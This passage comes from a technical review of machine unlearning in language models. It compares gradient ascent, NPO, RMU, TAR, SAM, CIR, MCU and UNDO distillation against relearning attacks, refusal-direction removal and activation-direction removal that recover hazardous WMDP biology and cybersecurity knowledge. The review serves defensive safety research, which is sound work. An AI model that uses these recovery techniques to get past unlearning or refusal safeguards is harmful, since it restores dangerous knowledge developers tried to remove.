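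The difference between the two mechanisms might explain why, after unlearning with gradient ascent or NPO but not with RMU, Pan and Wang could recover biology answers from one of their models by asking it to reconsider. If the model still forms the answer and only its last layers block it, a slightly different conversation might avoid the block. With RMU, the question would trigger the noise each time, so asking again wouldn't help. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and Shone and Dunlap's checkpoints had unlearned cybersecurity rather than biology.

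### Whether forgetting is a form of refusal

Earlier work found that refusals in language models depend largely on a single direction in the activations. Removing that direction makes a model comply with harmful requests. If unlearning were a kind of refusal, removing that direction should also restore the unlearned knowledge.

In August 2026, a researcher ran a smaller test of this on six public checkpoints of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had unlearned WMDP's biology material, but could properly check the idea in only one. That checkpoint combined RMU with ILU, the penalty that Wang and colleagues designed to make unlearning survive later training. Removing the refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but its biology score didn't recover. The 95% confidence interval excluded a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. In the gate model, this means that separate gates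 controlled the checkpoint's refusals and its access to the biology material.

Unlearning itself had disrupted refusals in several other checkpoints. The original model refused 98% of harmful requests, but it refused none after IDK-AP, a method that teaches a model to answer "I don't know". It also refused less often after RMU. A developer who unlearns one subject after safety tuning could therefore lose protection on others and would need to test refusals again.

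The same researcher then removed a different direction, the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on forget-set text. This requires both models' weights and some text on the forgotten subject, but no training. In a third test, they fine-tuned each checkpoint on school mathematics problems, which contain no biology. The original model scored 73% on the biology questions.

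| Method | Biology before | After removing the direction | After mathematics training | Change in MMLU after mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28% | 54% | 70% | −3 points |
| RMU with ILU | 34% | 58% | 58% | −6 points |
| NPO | 27% | 56% | 49% | −2 points |
| NPO with ILU | 27% | No confirmed gain | 44% | +2 points |
| Gradient difference | 26% | No confirmed gain | 54% | +30 points |
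| IDK-AP | 35% | 42% | 40% | −6 points |

For RMU, removing one direction recovered 57% of the lost accuracy, while removing random directions recovered none. This supports the view that RMU adds noise but leaves the knowledge intact. Gradient difference is the least informative case. Its MMLU score had fallen to 25% and recovered with the mathematics training, so the model may simply have regained the ability to answer questions.

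ILU held up well against later training in Wang and colleagues' own tests on Zephyr-7B. But on the Llama checkpoint unlearned using RMU with ILU, training on mathematics raised the biology score by 24 points. The protection may depend on the base model or on the settings of the later training.

The researcher also read small samples of the models' written answers after removing the direction. Among questions that changed from wrong to right, the reasoning supported the correct answer in 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for RMU with ILU. The rest gave the right letter without support, contradicted it or made no sense. Even on questions that these two models had answered correctly throughout, only 63% and 60% of the replies had sound reasoning, so unlearning had probably damaged the models' ability to explain any answer. The NPO models wrote incoherent text whatever the question, so their higher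 scores are weak evidence that an attacker could get useful information from them.

### Small networks with readable weights

In a model with billions of weights, researchers have to infer from tests like these whether a fact is still stored. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used networks so small that they could read the stored knowledge directly from the weights. They trained two-layer networks to recognise logical formulas such as

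$$(x_1\wedge x_2\wedge x_3\wedge x_4)\vee(x_5\wedge x_6\wedge x_7\wedge x_8)\vee\dots$$

Each $x$ is an input that is either true or false, $\wedge$ means "and", and $\vee$ means "or". The network should answer yes if all the inputs in at least one bracket, or *clause*, are true. Each clause stands for one piece of knowledge. "Positive" neurons in the first layer carry large weights on the inputs of the clauses they detect, and "negative" neurons suppress false alarms. An experimenter can see from these weights which clauses the network has stored.

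Kodama and colleagues erased a clause in three ways. The first was gradient ascent. For the second, they trained a copy of the network further on the clause, measured how the weights changed, and subtracted that change, called a *task vector*, from the original weights. For the third, distillation, they trained a new network to imitate the old one on data without the clause. They tuned each method until the network no longer recognised the target clause but still recognised the others.

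They then measured the cosine distance between the weights that encode the clauses before and after erasure, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. They also fine-tuned the networks for up to 60 passes over the data and counted how many passes the networks needed to recognise the target clause 80% of the time.

| | Gradient ascent | Task vector | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
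| Distance, positive neurons | 0.000 | 0.004 | 1.013 |
| Distance, negative neurons | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.989 |
| Median passes, training on the target clause | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Median passes, training on other clauses only | 37 | 14 | Never recovered |
| Runs that failed to recover from other clauses | 54% | 17% | 100% |

Gradient ascent reduced recognition of the target clause to zero but left its encoding almost unchanged, so it suppressed the clause rather than removing it. The clause often came back after training on new data that didn't contain it, which is the small-network version of benign relearning.

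The distilled network learned only from data without the clause, so it can serve as a rough never-trained reference. It needed 17 passes to learn the clause, compared with 7 after gradient ascent and 10 after the task vector. The ratios of 2.4 and 1.7 both suggest suppression. The distilled network never picked up the clause from the others, so the networks that did must have used something left in their weights.

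Kodama and colleagues also tested whether recovery retraces the erasure. Let $d_0$ be the difference in a clause's weights between the original and erased networks, and $d_f$ the difference between the erased and fine-tuned ones. They split $d_f$ into a part parallel to $d_0$ and a part at right angles, and computed

$$\frac{\lVert d_f^{\parallel}\rVert}{\lVert d_f\rVert}$$

The fraction averaged between 0.91 and 1.00 after erasure with a task vector. For a clause with four inputs, a random direction would average about 0.42, so random drift is a poor explanation.

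These values are weaker evidence than they seem that fine-tuning specifically reverses the erasure. The inputs within a clause are interchangeable, so almost any training might move their weights up or down together and produce a high fraction. The fraction also doesn't distinguish movement toward the original weights from movement away from them. In a full-sized language model, Wang and colleagues found a much less exact reversal after NPO, with a cosine of −0.41.

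These networks are tiny, and a clause is far simpler than knowledge of how to find a software flaw. But they show that gradient ascent can make a network fail a behavioural test completely while leaving its stored knowledge nearly intact.

### Whether removal after training is possible

A method can do badly on WMDP even if it erases everything in the forget set. The forget set is a collection of documents, but the benchmark's questions cover cybersecurity more broadly, so a method that removed exactly what those documents taught would leave many of the tested facts in place. According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap suspect a technique that really erased hazardous information might not do well on current tests.

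To lower the score across the whole subject, training has to change something that cybersecurity texts have in common. It is far easier to make a few neurons fire on all such text than to find and delete thousands of facts, many of which the forget set never mentions. Developers who choose methods by their WMDP scores may therefore be favoring methods that create these triggers.

Another obstacle is that unrelated facts share neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that contributes the word "John" both when the model names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. Disabling that neuron to make the model forget the hacking tool could also weaken its knowledge of the Bible. Their companion post reports that the neurons involved in a fact usually represent related concepts, so researchers can identify many of them.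 When they intervened on the neurons that help recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez. Precise changes to single facts may be feasible, but each change involves many neurons, and hazardous knowledge consists of a very large number of facts.

Shone and Dunlap believe that a trained model may be unable to completely forget any cybersecurity knowledge that was missing from the forget set. They propose separating hazardous information from the rest during training. Inc. Russia points out that the study doesn't prove full removal impossible, because its results concern particular models and methods. The experiments support the narrower claim about those models and methods well, at least for the methods whose answers came back after a small internal change. The broader claim that full removal is impossible is a reasonable conjecture. A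 single method would count strongly against it if it made a model relearn a whole subject as slowly as a reference model never trained on that subject.

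## Unlearning methods built to resist relearning

Even if nobody can remove a whole subject from a trained model, a developer might still make the knowledge much slower to recover. The formulas for gradient ascent, NPO and RMU don't account for later fine-tuning. Layered Unlearning and ILU each add some protection. Four other methods also build resistance into the unlearning, each based on a different idea of why relearning is so easy.

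### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, have the developer attack the model before anyone else does. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance or TAR, starts from a model that has been through ordinary unlearning. The developer fine-tunes a copy for 64 steps to bring the knowledge back and checks how well the attacked copy handles forget-set text. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same kind of attack would work less well, and repeats the cycle 750 times. The objective is

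$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the model's weights after a simulated attack, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model does badly on the forget set, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is low when the model still predicts retain-set text well and its hidden states there have hardly moved. The two $\lambda$s set the balance.

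Calculating exactly how each starting weight affects the result of 64 training steps may not be feasible, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed amount added to the weights. It finds the adjustment that would make the attacked copy worse and applies it to the original.

How long the model resists a simulated attack depends heavily on the choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$. Rewarding a high prediction error on the forget set taught the model to produce a very high error for the attacker's first few steps and a low one afterward. Rewarding uncertainty about the next word instead hindered the attacker throughout the simulated attack.

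TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against up to 26 attacks, which varied the data, learning rate and fine-tuning method. All the attacks need access to the model's weights. A standard attack ran for 500 steps, about eight times as long as the attacks simulated during TAR's training.

| WMDP subject | No unlearning | RMU, before attack | RMU, average after | TAR, before attack | TAR, average after |
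|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

TAR did far better than RMU, but it lowered accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions by an average of 10.6 points, compared with less than two for RMU.

An average over many attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker needs only one that works. TAR's biology average of 35.2% could come from about four of the 26 attacks recovering everything and the others recovering nothing. Tamirisa and colleagues report scores near chance for nearly all the attacks, but they found that TAR's resistance varied against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes LoRA, and against some learning rates outside the range used in training. An attacker would probably try LoRA first, because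 it takes less compute than full fine-tuning. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* also noted that TAR had no effect on some fine-tuning attacks, so an attacker may need to change the attack rather than train for longer.

TAR trains a model to be a bad starting point for fine-tuning, which doesn't require removing any knowledge. That fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that models trained with TAR still appear to compute the answers and suppress them near the output.

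TAR helped much less with safety tuning. After five fine-tuning attacks, an average of 63.9% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a TAR model trained to refuse harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary refusal-trained model. TAR also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test, from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Forgetting that survives small weight changes

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, look for weights where the forgetting holds even if someone changes them slightly. They use sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, a technique that other researchers developed to help models perform well on new data. The problem to solve is

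$$\min_\theta\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}\ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)\right]$$

- $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\ell_f$ is the forget loss, which is low when the model has stopped producing the forget set.
- $\delta$ is a change to the weights that stands in for a relearning attack. Its length, $\|\delta\|_2$, can be at most $\rho$.
- The inner maximum finds the allowed change that undoes the most forgetting, and the outer minimum looks for weights where even that change undoes little.
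- $\ell_r$ is the loss on the retain set, and $\lambda$ is the weight it gets.

Finding the worst $\delta$ exactly would be slow, so SAM assumes that the forget loss is a straight slope near $\theta$. The worst change then points directly uphill:

$$\delta^*=\rho\,\frac{\nabla\ell_f(\theta)}{\|\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\|_2}$$

Each training step moves a distance $\rho$ uphill, computes the forgetting update there, and applies it to the original weights. This is roughly the same as minimizing $\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\|\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\|_2$, which penalizes steep slopes.

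An invented model with only two weights shows why steepness matters. Let $x$ and $y$ be the distances that an attacker moves the two weights from their values after unlearning, and let the probability of the forgotten answer be $0.01\,e^{\ell_f}$. Suppose unlearning could end at either of two minima:

$$\ell_{\text{sharp}}=450x^2+50y^2,\qquad \ell_{\text{flat}}=20x^2+10y^2$$

| Attacker's change $(x,y)$ | Loss, sharp | Answer probability, sharp | Loss, flat | Answer probability, flat |
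|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1.0% | 0 | 1.0% |
| (0.1, 0) | 4.5 | 90% | 0.2 | 1.2% |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.1 | 1.1% |

Before the attack, both models give the answer 1% of the time, and ordinary unlearning has no reason to prefer either. Moving the first weight by 0.1 restores the answer almost completely at the sharp minimum and hardly at all at the flat one. With $\rho=0.1$, the inner maximum is 4.5 at the sharp minimum and 0.2 at the flat one, so SAM favours the flat one. (The slope is zero at the exact bottom of both, so the straight-slope shortcut distinguishes them only when the weights are slightly off the bottom, as they usually are during training.)

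An attacker can still recover the answer from the flat minimum with 90% probability by moving the first weight by about 0.47. Flatness makes the attacker move the weight nearly five times as far, so it helps only against an attacker who stops early.

Fan and colleagues added SAM to NPO and attacked Zephyr-7B with examples from the forget set. Before unlearning, the model scores about 64% on WMDP's biology questions.

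| Attack | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 20 examples, one pass | 43% | 30% |
| 20 examples, three passes | 63% | 41% |
| 40 examples, one pass | 61% | 50% |
| 60 examples, one pass | 63% | 55% |

SAM helped in every case and lowered MMLU by only two points more than NPO alone did. But the attacks were small, and after the largest, one pass over 60 examples, the model with SAM had regained about three quarters of the lost accuracy. Averaging over random weight changes instead of using the worst one gave less protection, with a score of 59% after the same attack. One would expect this from the invented example, where the sharp minimum is steep in only one direction.

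SAM also reduced recovery when the researchers fine-tuned the model on news, mathematics or film reviews, and it kept an automated jailbreak from recovering anything. In their MUSE tests, where the attacker trained on the forgotten text itself, the exact wording came back more readily than the facts did. Instruction tuning had the opposite effect in the mean teacher study, probably because its training data didn't contain the forgotten text.

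### Removing shared directions from the update

Sondej and Yang argue that relearning is easy because unlearning breaks shared representations. Their method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), filters those representations out of each weight update.

Let $a$ be the activations entering a layer for one piece of forget-set text, and $g$ the gradient at the layer's output, which shows how the output should change. An ordinary update with learning rate $\eta$ is

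$$\Delta W=-\eta\,g\,a^\top$$

For another text with activations $b$, this changes the layer's output by $-\eta\,g\,(a\cdot b)$, so the side effect depends on how much $a$ and $b$ overlap. Suppose the activations are $a=(10,1,0)$ for the capital of France and $b=(10,0,1)$ for the capital of Spain, where the first number encodes something common to both sentences. The update's effect is proportional to the dot product with $a$, which is 101 for France and 100 for Spain. If the first number is set to zero, these become 1 and 0, so the update affects only France, although it needs a larger step size to have the same effect.

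In a real model, the shared content isn't conveniently located in one number. CIR finds it with principal component analysis, which identifies the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. If $\hat m$ is the direction of the average activation and $p_1,\dots,p_k$ are the leading principal components, CIR computes

$$a'=a-(a\cdot\hat m)\,\hat m,\qquad a_{\text{pure}}=a'-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(a'\cdot p_i)\,p_i$$

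It does the same to $g$ and builds the update from the two filtered vectors. Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients.

They paired the filter with a new forget loss. The blocks where a model is thought to store most of its facts are called MLPs. If $o$ is an MLP's current output on forget-set text and $o_{\text{orig}}$ its original output, the loss is

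$$\frac{\max(0,\;o\cdot o_{\text{orig}})}{\text{average of }\|o_{\text{orig}}\|^2}$$

It reaches zero once the new output is at right angles to the old one, so the training doesn't keep pushing the output further away.

The attack was the held-out facts test with 100 passes over the supplied facts. In one search over settings, cybersecurity accuracy after the attack was 57.2% with Circuit Breakers, an earlier method that disrupts activations. Adding the CIR filter lowered it to 43.7%, and also switching to the new loss lowered it to 37.4%.

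The paper mainly claims that CIR lowered accuracy after the attack 80 times more than Circuit Breakers on biology and 30 times more on cybersecurity. Those ratios are large mostly because Circuit Breakers lowered accuracy so little. For example, if CIR lowered biology accuracy by 34 points, Circuit Breakers would have lowered it by about 0.4. CIR is also quick, taking less than three seconds per fact on one high-end chip.

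CIR has been tested on only a few hundred facts, and Sondej and Yang expect that real safety would require unlearning orders of magnitude more. It may also have to cover each language separately. In a small model, an ordinary update to unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" overlapped 54% with the update for the German version, 16% with the Russian and 4% with the Portuguese. CIR also assumes that whatever many texts share is irrelevant, which is reasonable for facts but not for tendencies such as deceptiveness, which may be encoded in very common representations.

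### Changing the minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, measured which changes an attack reverses. They ran forget-set text through Llama-3.1-8B and ranked the principal components of its activations. A few *dominant* components accounted for most of the variation, followed by a long tail of *minor* ones. Let $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ be the activations of the original model, the unlearned model and the model after relearning. For component $v_k$, the recovery ratio is

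$$R_k=\frac{\langle h_u-h_r,\,v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u-h_o,\,v_k\rangle}$$

A ratio of 1 means the attack reversed all of the change along that component, and 0 means it reversed none. Gradient ascent made most of its changes along the dominant components, where the attack often reversed more than 90% of the change. The attack reversed much less along the minor components. NPO and RMU showed the same pattern.

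Using a simplified linear model of training, Xiao and colleagues derive

$$R_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component, $T$ is the number of attack steps and $c$ is a constant. With invented values of $c=0.05$ and $T=100$, an attack reverses 99% of the change along a component with variance 1, but only 5% along one with variance 0.01. It would need 10,000 steps to reverse 99% of the latter.

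That formula predicts a delay rather than permanent forgetting. But the researchers also argue that minor components encode details specific to each text, so the attacker's examples change these components in conflicting ways that largely cancel out. If so, even a very long attack couldn't restore details of facts the attacker doesn't have, which would be close to removal.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning or MCU, hides the dominant components from the forget loss. It subtracts the average direction $v_0$ and the leading components from each activation:

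$$P(h)=h-\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\langle h,v_k\rangle\,v_k$$

MCU then computes the usual loss on $P(h)$. With RMU, it pushes $P(h)$ rather than $h$ itself toward the random target. With the MLP loss, it makes $P(h)$ perpendicular to $P(h_o)$. A developer can use both CIR and MCU, because CIR filters the update and MCU filters the loss.

### The same long attack on several methods

Xiao and colleagues also ran the held-out facts test on SAM and CIR, with 100 passes over the supplied facts for WMDP and 30 for Years. The table shows accuracy on the held-out facts after the attack, measured as the average probability assigned to the right answer, so chance is still 25%.

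| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning or attack | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| NPO | 57.1% | 66.7% | 63.4% |
| NPO with SAM | 57.7% | 61.9% | 62.9% |
| RMU | 54.6% | 49.8% | 64.3% |
| RMU with MCU | 53.9% | 48.7% | 54.9% |
| MLP loss | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% |
| MLP loss with MCU | 52.0% | 57.5% | 49.5% |
| MLP loss with CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
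| MLP loss with CIR and SAM | 28.5% | 31.4% | 36.9% |
| MLP loss with CIR and MCU | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

After the longer attack, cybersecurity accuracy for NPO with SAM returned to its original level, and the other two scores came close to theirs. SAM's advantage over plain NPO had almost disappeared, as one would expect if a flat minimum only means the attacker has to move the weights further.

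In another team's test, CIR held up much better. Measured above chance, the attack recovered about 37% of the original cybersecurity score, 12% of the biology score and 33% of the Years score. MMLU fell by no more than half a point. The WMDP attack was as long as Sondej and Yang's, so the test confirms their result but doesn't show how CIR would do against a stronger attack.

Adding MCU to CIR improved protection on all three data sets and reduced recovery of unlearned knowledge on two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B. MCU usually made little difference without CIR, so CIR seems to provide most of the protection. If the main problem were that unlearning changes the dominant components, MCU should have helped more by itself.

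The researchers conclude that SAM provides limited and inconsistent benefits, but in the full results in their appendix, CIR with SAM beats CIR with MCU on cybersecurity. This may be weak evidence either way, because the test used a fifth of 203 cybersecurity questions (about 41) and a fifth of 144 biology questions (about 29). Gaps of a few points between the best methods are too small to rank them.

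Xiao and colleagues also designed an attack for methods that change activations. The attacker trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations on the supplied facts. Someone who had the original model wouldn't need to do this, but it is a useful stress test. Unlearning by gradient ascent failed completely. With CIR and MCU combined, accuracy reached only 28.7% on cybersecurity and 28.0% on biology, compared with 31.6% and 26.4% under ordinary retraining, so neither attack was clearly the harder test for that combination.

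These experiments show that a developer can sometimes make pretrained facts hard to recover, even when the attacker has more than a hundred related facts. They did not include an attacker who trains on a large body of text about the whole field, and Xiao and colleagues did not test MCU against jailbreaks or quantization. Quantization could be a particular problem for CIR and MCU because both try to disturb the model as little as possible, and rounding weights to 4 bits can erase small changes.

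### Related and unrelated fine-tuning

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared twelve unlearning methods after a 100-step relearning attack on forget-set text and, separately, after 250 steps of training on an unrelated task, such as mathematics or classifying film reviews. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and WMDP's biology material, and reported the robustness scores only in plots.

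Relearning on the forget set undid more of the unlearning overall than fine-tuning on unrelated data did. Gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO, which push the model's predictions away from the original model's, generally resisted relearning better than RMU or refusal-based methods. On multiple-choice questions, however, RMU resisted unrelated fine-tuning better than NPO did.

That last result conflicts with other tests. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on Zephyr-7B, fine-tuning on unrelated tasks undid most of RMU's effect and much less of NPO's. The August 2026 test on public checkpoints of Llama-3-8B-Instruct also found much more recovery after RMU. How well a type of method resists unrelated fine-tuning evidently depends on the checkpoint and training settings, so choosing a method by its type alone would be unwise.

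Adding SAM, ILU or TAR improved resistance to both kinds of training. Chongyu Fan and Sijia Liu worked on both this comparison and the original SAM study, so the comparison is an independent check on TAR but not on SAM. Latent adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand disturbances to its activations instead of its weights, did not consistently improve on RMU.

The comparison also scored the models' written answers, using a classifier to check whether each one implied the correct answer. According to *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, an earlier benchmark by Che and colleagues (2025), *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used only multiple-choice accuracy. The two kinds of score can differ considerably. NPO and RMU had similar multiple-choice scores, but NPO made all four answer letters about equally improbable and left the model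 producing repeated fragments, while RMU rearranged the letters' probabilities. NPO barely lowered scores on multiple-choice tests of general ability, but it clearly harmed the model's ability to follow instructions and solve mathematics problems. TAR also did markedly worse than RMU on those tasks.

In the Open-QA test, the model wrote out its answers, but it still saw the four options and two worked examples of replying with one of them. A good score therefore doesn't show that an attacker could get the information without a list that already included the right answer.

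### The value of a higher cost

Incomplete removal may still be worthwhile if recovering the knowledge takes enough computing power to deter most attackers. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that attackers have limited computing power and won't use a significant fraction of what it took to pretrain the model, since with that much they could train their own model without safeguards.

The argument is strongest for companies that offer fine-tuning as a service. A longer attack costs the customer more and usually requires more data, which gives the company more chances to notice it. With open weights, one person can carry out the attack and share the recovered model, so others can use it without repeating the attack. The cost would therefore have to deter even the most capable attacker who is willing to share.

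Researchers' attacks so far have used far less compute than that. Sondej and Yang report that unlearning a model and then attacking it with up to 100 passes took between 15 minutes and two hours on one chip. With SAM, an attack that once needed only a few examples needs roughly this much compute, which might stop a casual user but not a determined one.

Once recovering the removed knowledge takes as much effort as teaching it to a comparable model that never had it, making recovery harder brings little further benefit, because an attacker could start from that other model instead. None of the four original studies measured the effort of teaching a model the WMDP knowledge from scratch, so it is unclear how close any of the methods comes to this threshold. The effect on ordinary users is easier to compare, with TAR lowering general accuracy by more than ten points and CIR by half a point or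 less.

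## Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

TAR, SAM, CIR and MCU all adjust the weights that learned the unwanted knowledge. A developer can instead replace those weights by training a new model, the *student*, to reproduce the outputs of the unlearned model, the *teacher*. This is called *distillation*, and companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of large models.

The student learns from all of the teacher's next-token probabilities, not just from the correct token. If $p_T(v\mid x)$ and $p_S(v\mid x)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to token $v$ after text $x$, training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence

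$$D=\sum_v p_T(v\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_T(v\mid x)}{p_S(v\mid x)}$$

which is zero only when the two models agree on every token. The teacher's weights don't appear in the formula, so a student that starts from random weights can learn only what the teacher's outputs reveal. In Kodama and colleagues' tiny logic networks, a distilled student never recovered the missing clause from training on other clauses. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested the idea on language models. (A different Lee led the work on MUSE.)

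### Two students of one oracle

The team first asked whether perfect behaviour is enough. They trained a small model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The knowledge to remove was Korean. They also trained the reference model, which they call the *oracle*, on the English alone. In a parallel experiment with arithmetic problems, models with 300 million weights had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

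They then trained two students to match the oracle's outputs on both English and Korean text. One student started from the model that knew Korean and the other from random weights. By the end of training, both students gave almost the same probabilities as the oracle.

Finally, they fine-tuned the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates and took the attacker's best result at each point. The attack used about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean that the first model had been trained on. The student that started from this model relearned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights relearned it slowly, at about the same rate as the oracle. The arithmetic experiment had the same outcome.

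Matching the oracle's behaviour therefore doesn't show that the knowledge has been removed, because very different weights can produce the same outputs. In the gate model, a network that starts with the knowledge can match the oracle just by shutting the gate.

The first student's results suggest that a model could score perfectly on a measure such as TOFU's forget quality and still relearn the facts much faster than the reference model, which was never trained on them.

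The first student also had more training in total, which might have made it faster at learning any language. A control model that first learned English and French, and was then trained to match the oracle, would show how much of the first student's speed came from having known Korean.

### An unlearned model as the teacher

A developer who had an oracle could simply release it, so in practice the teacher must be a model unlearned by ordinary methods. Lee and colleagues tried gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt (which pushes the model toward giving every token the same probability on forget-set text). They distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialised model of the same design, using the original training text. Every student relearned more slowly than its teacher, and some relearned almost as slowly as the oracle.

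The teacher's quality affected how well the student resisted relearning. Before unlearning, the arithmetic model solved about 87% of the addition and subtraction problems and about 87% of the problems it was meant to unlearn. The MaxEnt teacher still solved 80% of the addition and subtraction problems and only 1.3% of the others. The RMU teacher solved 62% and 6.8%, and its student resisted relearning less well than the MaxEnt teacher's student, though still better than a model unlearned with RMU but not distilled.

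This procedure takes about as many training steps as the original training did, so it saves little or no compute compared with retraining from scratch, but it requires less labelling. The language experiment needed labels for less than 0.01% of the training text, whereas filtering the data before training means finding all of the Korean text.

### Partly randomising the weights

The team's practical method, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs or UNDO, reduces the compute by starting the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

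$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ holds the unlearned model's weights, $N$ is a set of random weights like those a new model starts with, $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage, and $\beta$ scales the noise. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its random counterpart is 0.3. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, the new weight is $0.4\times0.5+0.6\times0.1\times0.3=0.218$. At these settings, most of the damage comes from shrinking the old weight. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, only the random weight remains.

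The damaged student then learns from its teacher, the undamaged unlearned model, until it regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or has gone through the original training text once. More damage takes longer to repair but leaves less of the unlearned knowledge to recover.

Lee and colleagues measure robustness on a scale from ordinary unlearning to retraining without the forget set:

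$$\text{robustness}=\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{retrained}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

where each $P$ is a model's performance on the forget set after the relearning attack. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the attack brings the unlearned model to 80% on multiplication and division, the retrained model to 50% and the UNDO model to 65%. Robustness is then $(65-80)/(50-80)=50\%$. If retraining takes 1,000 steps and repairing the damaged student takes 300, UNDO costs 30% as many steps.

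Those percentages are close to the real trade-off between compute and robustness. A commenter on the team's post about the work, *Distillation robustifies unlearning*, estimated that 50% robustness takes around 30% of the compute needed to train from scratch, and called this "brutally expensive". The team replied that developers previously had no such intermediate option.

| Method | Training steps, relative to retraining | Robustness |
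|---|---|---|
| Unlearning only | Very few | 0% |
| UNDO, moderate damage | About 30% | About 50% |
| UNDO, strongest setting | 60–80% | About 100% |
| Retraining without the forget set | 100% | 100% |

Counting steps leaves out the compute used to run the teacher. By the usual estimate, running a teacher of the same size alongside the student adds roughly a third to the compute for each step. That would raise the 60–80% to about 80–107% and remove most of the saving. The team suggests that large developers may have faster ways to distil.

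In these small experiments, UNDO withstood a 500-step attack better than SAM and RepNoise, an earlier method that adds noise to a model's internal representations. However, both unlearning and distillation reduced the abilities the model was meant to keep. The arithmetic teacher solved 80% of the retained problems, down from 87% before unlearning, so a student that stopped at 95% of the teacher's score would solve about 76%.

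### Results on WMDP

For WMDP, the team used Gemma-2-2B, an existing open model with about two billion weights. They unlearned biology or cybersecurity with MaxEnt or RMU, then applied UNDO with $\alpha=0.25$ and $\beta=0$. They attacked the models by fine-tuning them on several mixtures of forget-set and retain-set text, in some cases after shrinking the weights by 5%. UNDO slowed relearning in both subjects with either unlearning method.

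However, its overall balance between robustness and retained ability was no better than that of several other methods, including SAM. UNDO lowered MMLU by an average of 4.88%, and stronger damage was much worse:

| Damage ($\alpha$) | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At $\alpha=0.6$, the setting that worked well in the small experiments, Gemma did no better than guessing. The team attributes this to too little training. Repairing this much damage in the small experiments took 20% to 35% of the original training text, but the budget for Gemma allowed only 300 million tokens, 0.015% of its original 2 trillion.

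That explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that more training would fix the problem. With $\beta=0$, the experiment also multiplied every weight by 0.75 without randomising any of them. This left their relative sizes unchanged, so much of the old knowledge may have survived. The evidence that UNDO can match retraining comes entirely from models with 100 million and 300 million weights.

### The cost for a large model

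The WMDP runs took about seven hours on one high-end chip. If compute grows in proportion to the amount of text, using 35% of Gemma's original training text would take about 2,300 times as long, or roughly 16,000 chip-hours. A company with a thousand such chips could do that in a day. A model a hundred times larger, trained on ten times as much text, would need about 16 million chip-hours.

Lee and colleagues think their finding is most convenient for companies that already plan to distil a model, because unlearning the hazardous material first would cost them little extra. But if a company's student starts from a pretrained model that already knows the hazardous material, distillation could leave that knowledge in place, as it did with the first student of the oracle. The method also suits a single removal before release better than a steady flow of deletion requests, because each batch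 would need another distillation.

### Knowledge that leaks through the teacher

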